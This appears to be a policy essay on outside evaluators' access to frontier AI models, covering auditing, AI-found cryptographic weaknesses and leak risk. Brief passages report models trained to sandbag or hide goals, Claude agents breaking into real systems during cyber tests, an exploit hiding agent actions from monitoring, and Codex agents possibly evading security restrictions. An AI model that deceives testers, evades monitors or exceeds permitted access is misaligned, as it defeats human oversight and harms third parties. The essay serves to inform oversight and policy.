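The public wording accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the company thought its models were to its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

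METR had unusually good evidence for that review. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, training measurements, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR called the access unprecedented, although Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

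Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The benchmark scores gave a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast, but changing one assumption about task difficulty moved it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider who has only those scores can't tell whether progress has barely accelerated or almost tripled in speed. METR based its judgment partly on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen.

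METR wrote that the redactions made readers depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight even from people who distrust the first, because helping every developer speed up would worsen the problem METR was studying. But it can't justify keeping the details from every official who might have to respond to that problem, since officials could read them under secrecy rules.

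Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. In early 2026, METR assessed risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The amount of redaction probably depends on what is being evaluated. Evaluators can judge whether agents might misbehave largely from how they act, but to judge how fast a company is progressing, they need the measurements that its rivals would most like to have.

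### What deeper access lets testers find

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send prompts and read answers will miss important faults. They wanted auditors to be able to examine a model's weights and internal activity, train it further, and see documents about how the company built it. To protect the developer's secrets, they proposed having auditors work on secured systems or at the company's offices, much as METR's staff now do.

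An Anthropic experiment the following year gave this argument some support. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only hosted access and failed. One failure is weak evidence, since that team might have been unlucky. The experiment also does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which matters to a company that would share only one of them.

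AISI researchers then studied a harder problem, a model that deliberately does badly on tests to seem less capable than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave testers five models, some trained to hide their abilities, and the testers could not reliably identify which. Methods based only on the models' answers failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Methods based on the models' internal activity were more promising but also unreliable. Further training worked, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the hidden ability. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove deception.

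This gives developers and evaluators room to compromise. A tester who wants to train a model further doesn't need the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own computers and return the result. Reading a model's internal activity reveals more about its design, but a tester could do that on the company's premises. Neither experiment tested whether auditors do better when they know the architecture, so neither shows whether Anthropic's exclusion makes audits less effective.

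Hosted access with the safeguards switched off, as in AISI's July tests of Mythos 5, may be enough to measure dangerous abilities that aren't hidden. It would not reveal a hidden ability of the kind that Taylor and colleagues planted.

Some faults are in the company's own systems and records, and testing the model will not reveal them. During their three weeks at OpenAI, the researchers from METR and Redwood saw internal code and documents that ordinary testers never see. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

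An evaluator may not know what information is missing. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. During its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it remained unsure of its final assessment.

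A company can also discover incidents it had missed while preparing material for outsiders. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

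## The case that restrictions buy little time

Anthropic cut most of the evidence from METR's study of the company's research speed, partly because the details could help other companies go faster. Critics of such restrictions doubt that secrecy slows anyone down for long. They argue that other laboratories are working on the same problems with similar tools and will soon find or copy whatever one company withholds, while defenders lose time to prepare.

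This argument is hardest to defend for AI-assisted code-breaking. A method for breaking the internet's encryption would be very valuable to a spy service, and replacing the vulnerable systems will take years, so even a short delay could matter.

### What the companies found

Many encrypted connections begin with two computers using an elliptic curve to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. Each computer picks a secret number k, adds up k copies of a standard point G on the curve, and sends the result, Q = kG. Calculating Q is quick, but on a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known attack for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover k from Q. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly ten trillion years. If a mathematical shortcut reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks.

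Few people know how large a shortcut the AI companies have found toward breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing it privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

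The companies have not named the algorithms. Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report that the research had sharply shortened the time until attackers could break two widely used elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519. The report relied on one unnamed source, who said the research did not affect RSA, the other main method of public-key cryptography. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince had received a briefing, but he may have just been giving cautious advice.

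Anthropic has also published cryptographic research that is easy to confuse with these findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use. On 30 November the company released four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of two of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is an algorithm that needs a quantum computer and beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

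Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said the NSA's warning two days later concerned a different discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed that the two are unrelated.

Anthropic handled the lattice results much more openly. It shared drafts with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, then published the most important papers in full so that others could test them. It seems to withhold only attacks that someone might already be able to use.

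### The request to pause and the December warnings

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, and to limit any further work to small teams that stayed in close touch with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026). The NSA made the request before rumours about broken encryption began to spread in late November, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

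VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), their later statement suggests that they are still running encryption tests. Those tests would be compatible with the second half of the request if small teams were running them.

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA, ONCD and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. They also expected such abilities to spread widely, including to criminals and US adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. So the government doesn't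 expect secrecy to last and is trying to finish the repairs before these abilities spread.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are as old as the algorithms themselves, so the models revealed them but did not create them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they were strengthening safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

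### Who learned what

| Recipient | What it is known to have learned |
|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | The companies' private reports, from the summer onwards |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | A briefing from the NSA |
| Cloudflare | A briefing whose details its chief executive said he could not yet give |
| Outside cryptographers | Drafts of Anthropic's lattice papers; no known access to the withheld findings |
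| The public | That the weaknesses exist and do not affect the US post-quantum standards |

Britain received more information than the public did, but how much more is unclear. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed the NCSC, and that the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times the discovery was new and "valid". Whitehouse could not have vouched for that from the NSA's public warning alone, but he might have relied on the NSA's judgment. There is no public evidence that the NCSC has the method or that the NSA briefed it before 2 December. It is also not known whether AISI learned anything.

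The briefing went to an agency with decades of intelligence ties to the NSA. It shows that Washington can tell an ally about a finding without sharing the model that made it. The Australian Signals Directorate also alerted government bodies and large businesses after the American warning, though the alert may have relied on public information.

### Why secrecy could help here

Some US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, because security assessments have rated both companies as unable to withstand the most capable state hackers. A stolen mathematical method is also easy to use. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* notes that the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb after acquiring details of the American design, and argues that a mathematical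 breakthrough can be used almost as soon as it is known. That slightly overstates the case here, because the companies think they would need a lot of computing power to complete the work. But China has large computing clusters, so needing that power would slow it less than needing a bomb factory slowed the Soviet Union.

Withholding the attack method also harms defenders less than withholding a software flaw does. Somebody has to know where a software flaw is to fix it, but an organisation can fix weak cryptography by switching to another algorithm. NIST has already published the replacements, so the NSA could tell everybody to switch without explaining how the attack works.

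An earlier case went much the same way. In 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful code-breaking technique now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, they kept it secret but strengthened the cipher against it, which protected users without their knowing why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990, so the secret lasted roughly 16 years.

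Other secrets in the field didn't last as long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a version of RSA in 1973, and three academics in the United States published the same idea in 1977. In both cases, few people outside governments worked on cryptography, and none had an AI model that could try thousands of approaches.

The secrecy in December only partly worked. NSA officials did not name the weak algorithms, but the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the wording of their advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The next day, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256. Attackers could read the same advisory and probably learned from it where to look.

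Valsorda thought that organisations could use RSA and stronger curves as a stopgap while they prepared for the full change. NBC's source would support using RSA this way, but Prince's advice would not, so an organisation that could switch to RSA in a week doesn't know whether it would gain anything. If the agencies are sure that RSA is safe, saying so would help many defenders and tell attackers little that they haven't already guessed.

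### The objection from rediscovery

According to a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote that week that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in continuing the research, but their researchers found the weaknesses separately, which is some of the best evidence for her claim.

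This suggests that the discoveries depended more on having a very capable model than on an idea only one person could have had. A third laboratory with a similar model might make them too, especially now that it knows there is something to find. It is hard to estimate how soon, because the companies haven't published the dates of their discoveries. Both companies also had leading unreleased models, so the fact that they made the discoveries at nearly the same time is weaker evidence of how soon a laboratory a year behind could do so.

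Whether a pause is sensible depends partly on what the researchers would be studying. Once everyone knows that they must replace 256-bit curves, defenders learn little from a faster attack on those curves, and thieves have something better to steal. Research on the replacements can be more useful to defenders. Anthropic's lattice papers lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, which underlie two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but raised its confidence in unstructured ones. If a pause had prevented that work, governments would be moving to the new standards knowing less about where they might fail.

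More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November. The group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. A company could publish much of this without revealing a working attack. The group also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that a connection stays secure unless an attacker breaks both.

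The NSA's request was unusual because, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review, nobody had pushed to regulate basic cryptography research for several decades. The last serious dispute was in the 1970s, when the NSA objected to academic publication. Stanford Magazine's *keeping secrets* recounts that Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, had tried to avoid sensitive areas, but NSA staff would not tell him which ones to avoid. Unlike the AI companies, university researchers do not know which of the companies' findings worry the agency, so they could unknowingly rediscover the same weaknesses and publish them.

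Some critics also distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had promoted a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which became part of a US standard. The House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 in 2015 to stop the standards body from using its funds to work with the NSA or CIA on altering cryptographic standards, but the measure never became law. Its sponsor, Thomas Massie, now expects AI to find more hidden weaknesses.

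Close contact with the companies' research teams would also let the NSA learn of new weaknesses before anyone fixes them. But in this case the agency urged a faster move away from the weak algorithms, and did so earlier than even the companies expected. This counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep these weaknesses for its own use.

Secrecy also makes rumours worse. In late November, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted a hash of its title, a code computed from the text. Because he hadn't added random characters to the title before hashing it, people could check their guesses against the code, and somebody had recovered the title by the next morning. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that everyone who kept the lattice results secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. The rumours did go well beyond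 the facts, although some of the people spreading them were right that the companies had found something more serious.

### How long a lead lasts

If finding such weaknesses requires a capable model, how long secrecy helps depends on how far behind the next laboratory is. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates are old for this field, but in late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still only months behind.

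These comparisons use released models, but OpenAI and Anthropic made their cryptographic discoveries with unreleased ones, so the lead in December was probably longer than the published gap. Skill at code-breaking may also spread faster or slower than general ability. The June dispute over Fable 5 provides a more direct but narrow comparison. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities that had led the government to cut off access to Fable 5, so there was no lead on those tasks.

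Open-weight models matter more than their rank suggests, because nobody could withdraw one that proved able to find the weaknesses in elliptic curves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies are warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It also reports critics' point that companies with closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of their competitors, though that commercial motive doesn't make the warning wrong.

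Rivals can also shorten the gap by distillation, or training on another model's answers. AESOP Academy (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily produce, so counting messages would not have been enough to catch them. In April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation.

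In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the American lead is shrinking, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stricter checks on customers could lengthen the lead considerably if the official is right, but if the others are right, the lead will keep shrinking even without distillation.

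Outsiders can distill a model only if they can query it, so delaying a release prevents rivals from distilling the model during the delay. Withholding it from AISI as well adds almost no protection, since the distillers Anthropic describes used false customer accounts, not a government tester's login. Distillation would not expose a method stored in a company's files unless the model had learned the method and its safeguards failed to block the answer.

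### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Critics of AI restrictions often point to the US controls on encryption in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export it only with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few supercomputers. The US version used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

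Foreigners got strong encryption despite US export controls. PGP, an American program for encrypting email, spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption products of their own. The US government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but much of the internet's software kept the weak encryption settings made for export. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could force some modern browsers and websites to use those settings, so the controls were still harming defenders 15 years later.

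The comparison with the 1990s controls is strongest for restrictions on something foreigners can get elsewhere, as Anthropic said was true of the abilities behind the June directive. It is weaker for the December findings, because the 1990s controls tried to withhold a means of protection that was already available in published mathematics and software sold in shops. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding an unpublished attack, and every government is free to use the new standards that protect against it.

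### What a few months are worth

The more repairs people complete during a delay, the more the delay helps. Suppose secrecy keeps the method from hostile states for six months after the December warning. The table compares that delay with the time organisations had given themselves to replace their cryptography. The dates for Google and Cloudflare come from quantum.security, and the federal deadline, which an executive order set in June, comes from AFCEA.

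| Systems | Target | Months from early December 2026 | Share covered by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 | At least 86% |
| Google's and Cloudflare's | 2029 | Up to 37 | At least 16% |
| Critical US federal systems | End of 2030 | 49 | 12% |

OpenAI and Anthropic brought their target forward from several years away, and plan to finish their critical systems even sooner. The administration also says it is speeding up the federal work, so the last figure may be too pessimistic. But some delays come from hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists planning to replace hardware among the agency's instructions. Owners may be unable to update the signature checks built into some equipment. The NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

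In six months, agencies could still protect more than 12% of the federal government's valuable secrets, because they can start with their most sensitive systems. If a quarter of the systems held most of those secrets and agencies could replace those systems within a year, they could replace about half of them in six months.

The delay is worth much less for messages that spies have already recorded. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence agencies store encrypted data until they can read it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this danger, in which x is the number of years the information must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some of the information will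 become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose diplomatic messages must stay secret for ten years, and the system that carries them will take four years to replace. If an attack becomes possible in one year, there will be 13 years between that point and the date when the last messages sent over the old encryption no longer need to be secret. This is Mosca's measure, x + y − z, where x is how long the messages must stay secret, y is how long the system takes to replace, and z is the time until an attack is possible. Withholding the method for another six months cuts the 13 years to 12.5. The same delay matters more for a bank's one-day login code on a system due for replacement in seven months. If the attack were possible in six months, the code would be at risk for about a month, and a six-month delay would remove the risk completely.

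Digital signatures, which prove who sent something such as a software update, benefit more from a delay than stored messages do. A spy can't go back and forge last year's update, so breaking an old signature scheme is useful only while computers still trust it. Cloudflare says that more than 65% of the traffic people generate on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, and that signatures and certificates are the harder part. A few extra months would therefore help with much of the work that remains on such networks.

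Those months help only if defenders know they need to hurry. The companies were talking to the government from the summer, but the NSA did not issue its public warning until December. If the danger was already clear in August, most organisations lost about four months, more than half the time OpenAI and Anthropic have now allowed for replacing their own systems. The companies have refused to publish dates, so outsiders cannot tell how firm the findings were that early. Officials could have asked organisations to replace their systems faster without describing the findings, since the threat from quantum computers was already a public reason to switch.

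## Whether each additional recipient makes a leak more likely

Keeping the encryption findings secret gains time only until someone steals or leaks them. Supporters of restrictions want the United States to share less with allied testers, because each organisation that receives a secret is another that could leak it or have it stolen. Critics reply that the developers are already so vulnerable to theft and leaks that sharing with a careful tester in London adds very little risk. Both sides accept that sharing adds some risk, but they disagree about how much.

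### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of security for model weights is a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each security level describes what a company needs to stop the corresponding group, in addition to what the lower levels require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
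|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Several people's approval for sensitive access; a programme to catch insiders; two independent layers of security |
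| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | Storage with no connection to the outside world, except for models in use; eight layers |

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach security level 5 (SL5), and that some of the measures would take years. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now gives more detailed requirements for that level.

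In one example from RAND (2024), an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance. The example assumes an ordinary technology company with level-one security, and success means only getting closer to the model's weights, so these figures are not the odds of stealing a model from Anthropic or OpenAI today.

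The scale covers only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a separate scale for technical know-how, which can leak through a conversation or a screen a visitor can see. They judge that a company could reasonably aim for level four on its weights and only level two on its know-how. A tester's findings are more like know-how than weights, so a good rating for weights would not show that a company or institute can keep a jailbreak secret.

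### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has looked closely at how both companies protect themselves, as saying that the two are "not even fully" at level three.

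Whether the companies have reached level three matters because it is the first level that covers insiders. A company just below it may be unable to stop a disgruntled employee, let alone one recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and put sophisticated insiders and the best state hackers outside their scope. It listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a limit on outgoing data, but redacted caveats to six of them. A company has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings. Anthropic's claim that no other frontier developer does better is less convincing because it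 serves the company's interests.

Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has also said that the companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving knows the companies from helping to run a testing institute, but that role might also incline him to see the developers as the less secure party.

There is no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. It also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules on using its development computers. Rosen says real protection against states would also mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access, which would slow development. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting employee access. Some thought weights could not be safe unless a company cut access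 to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Nobody has published a comparable rating for AISI, CAISI or any private evaluator, so critics of the restrictions can show that the developers' security is weak, but not that AISI's is any stronger.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

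On 9 October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say cameras recorded him nearly a dozen times in September near the room, where he had no authority to attend meetings. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that he allegedly went in on 5 October and checked behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

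The Indian Express reports that a court filing describes regular contact between the engineer and a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part, and prosecutors have not yet proved any of the allegations.

The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This is only partly reassuring, because a recorder can be used to steal know-how, and a good idea can be explained in a meeting in a minute. Denying foreign testers access to OpenAI's models would not have prevented the device from being placed in the room.

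### Earlier lapses at OpenAI

Some former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been raising security concerns with its leaders since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the five said the company did not regularly review the security of internal tools, such as those researchers use to stress-test new models.

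OpenAI disputes part of this. It says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository does not hold the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, it also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026.

Two break-ins give the complaints some support. In 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but if every employee could read those details, that is the wide access staff were worried about. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.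 Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI, whereas a spy would have kept them secret.

### Known breaches by where they began

Other organisations have had breaches. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

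The clearest contractor case also involves Anthropic. In April 2026, the company learned from an outside tip that a few workers at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

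| Where it began | Case | What is known to have got out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Intruder in OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 |
| Developer | Google employee, arrested in 2024 | Thousands of confidential pages |
| Developer | Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, July 2026 | Internal code, seen by researchers who reported it |
| Developer | Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | Nothing confirmed |
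| Developer | Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, October 2026 | Contacts and account records; model details, if Cathedral is right |
| Contractor | Stolen key to Anthropic's models, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview |
| Outside holders of weights | Meta's LLaMA, 2023; a Mistral model, 2024 | The weights themselves |
| Private evaluator | Stolen key at METR, 2026 | Use of models already on release |
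| Government tester | None confirmed | Nothing known |

The table leaves out the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in September, because no public evidence shows that they leaked anything. It also leaves out the summer's agent intrusions, which harmed other people's systems but did not reveal secrets about the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of these intrusions to a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator, and another began at AISI.

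Most of the known cases began at developers, which supports the critics of restrictions. But the two cases in which weights leaked permanently, LLaMA and the Mistral model, support restrictions. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks followed the sharing of weights with outsiders, but nothing public suggests that AISI has ever held an American company's weights.

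AISI's staff are also a small share of the people with hosted access. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms with the blocking filters for biological weapons switched off. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admits that somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. AISI had about 100 employees. Its testers get more dangerous access, often to unreleased models with their cyber safeguards off, so the headcounts are not directly comparable. Even so, a developer that wanted to give attackers fewer routes to its models would have gained more by checking its contractors than by cutting off AISI.

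### What publicity does to the list

A list of known breaches leaves out the most skilled attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew about had never become public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to run its copy in secret. The cases above mostly involve insiders who were caught and hackers who wanted credit, so we can learn little from them about the attackers that levels four and five should stop.

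A leak at a government institute could also stay hidden for longer than one at a developer, because the institute's staff work under secrecy law. Breaches at developers come to light through prosecutions, former employees, risk reports and security startups that want attention. AISI disclosed its July incident within a week, but that incident had affected outsiders who might have reported it anyway.

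Developers also have far more people who could leak. Suppose, for illustration, that several developers with 10,000 employees between them had five known breaches in three years, or one for every 6,000 years of employment. A tester with 100 equally careless employees would accumulate 300 years of employment over the same period and have about a 95% chance of no breach. AISI's clean public record is therefore what we would expect even if its staff were no more careful than developers' employees.

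### Adding up the risk

The following figures are also illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that a secret has a 10% chance each year of leaking from the developer and a 2% chance of leaking from an ally, and that the two risks are independent. The secret stays safe only if neither organisation leaks it, so the chance of a leak is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%

The ally adds 1.8 percentage points to a risk that was already 10%. If the developer improves its security until its own risk is 1%, the total becomes:

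1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98%

The ally adds just under two points of risk, almost the same as before, but this is now about two-thirds of the total. An official who thought early British testing justified two points of risk in the first case should think the same in the second.

The best way to reduce the risk further differs between the two cases. In the first, halving the developer's risk would lower the total by 4.9 points, while cutting off the ally would lower it by only 1.8. In the second, halving the developer's risk would lower the total by just half a point, while cutting off the ally would lower it by two. Recipients therefore matter more as developers improve their own security. Judging by the December ratings, though, the companies are probably still closer to the first case.

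The likelihood of a leak depends much more on how many recipients there are than on whether there is one at all. Twenty countries and the European Union signed October's call for controls on frontier models. The table shows how likely a leak would be if each recipient carried the same 2% risk.

| Recipients | Total risk if the developer's is 10% | Total risk if the developer's is 1% |
|---|---|---|
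| None | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| 21 | 41.1% | 35.2% |

With 21 recipients, even excellent security at the developer does little to prevent a leak. Sharing with one or two trusted institutes is much easier to justify than sharing with every ally.

With a single ally, the assumption of independence makes little difference to the total. If the ally leaks only in years when the developer leaks too, the total is 10%. If the two never leak in the same year, it is 12%. The assumption that the ally's risk stays at 2% whatever the developer does is more doubtful. A spy service needs only one copy of a secret and will look for the easiest place to get it. If the developer cut its risk to 1% and attackers turned to the ally, raising the ally's risk to 5%, the total would be about 6% instead of 3%. So a developer that improves its security has a reason to ask its testers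 to improve theirs.

### How hosted access changes the sum

Everything so far assumes that both organisations hold the same secret. With hosted access, AISI never holds the weights, so its 2% risk of having them stolen falls to roughly zero and the total stays at 10%. AISI adds risk only for what it does hold, such as login details, test results and jailbreaks.

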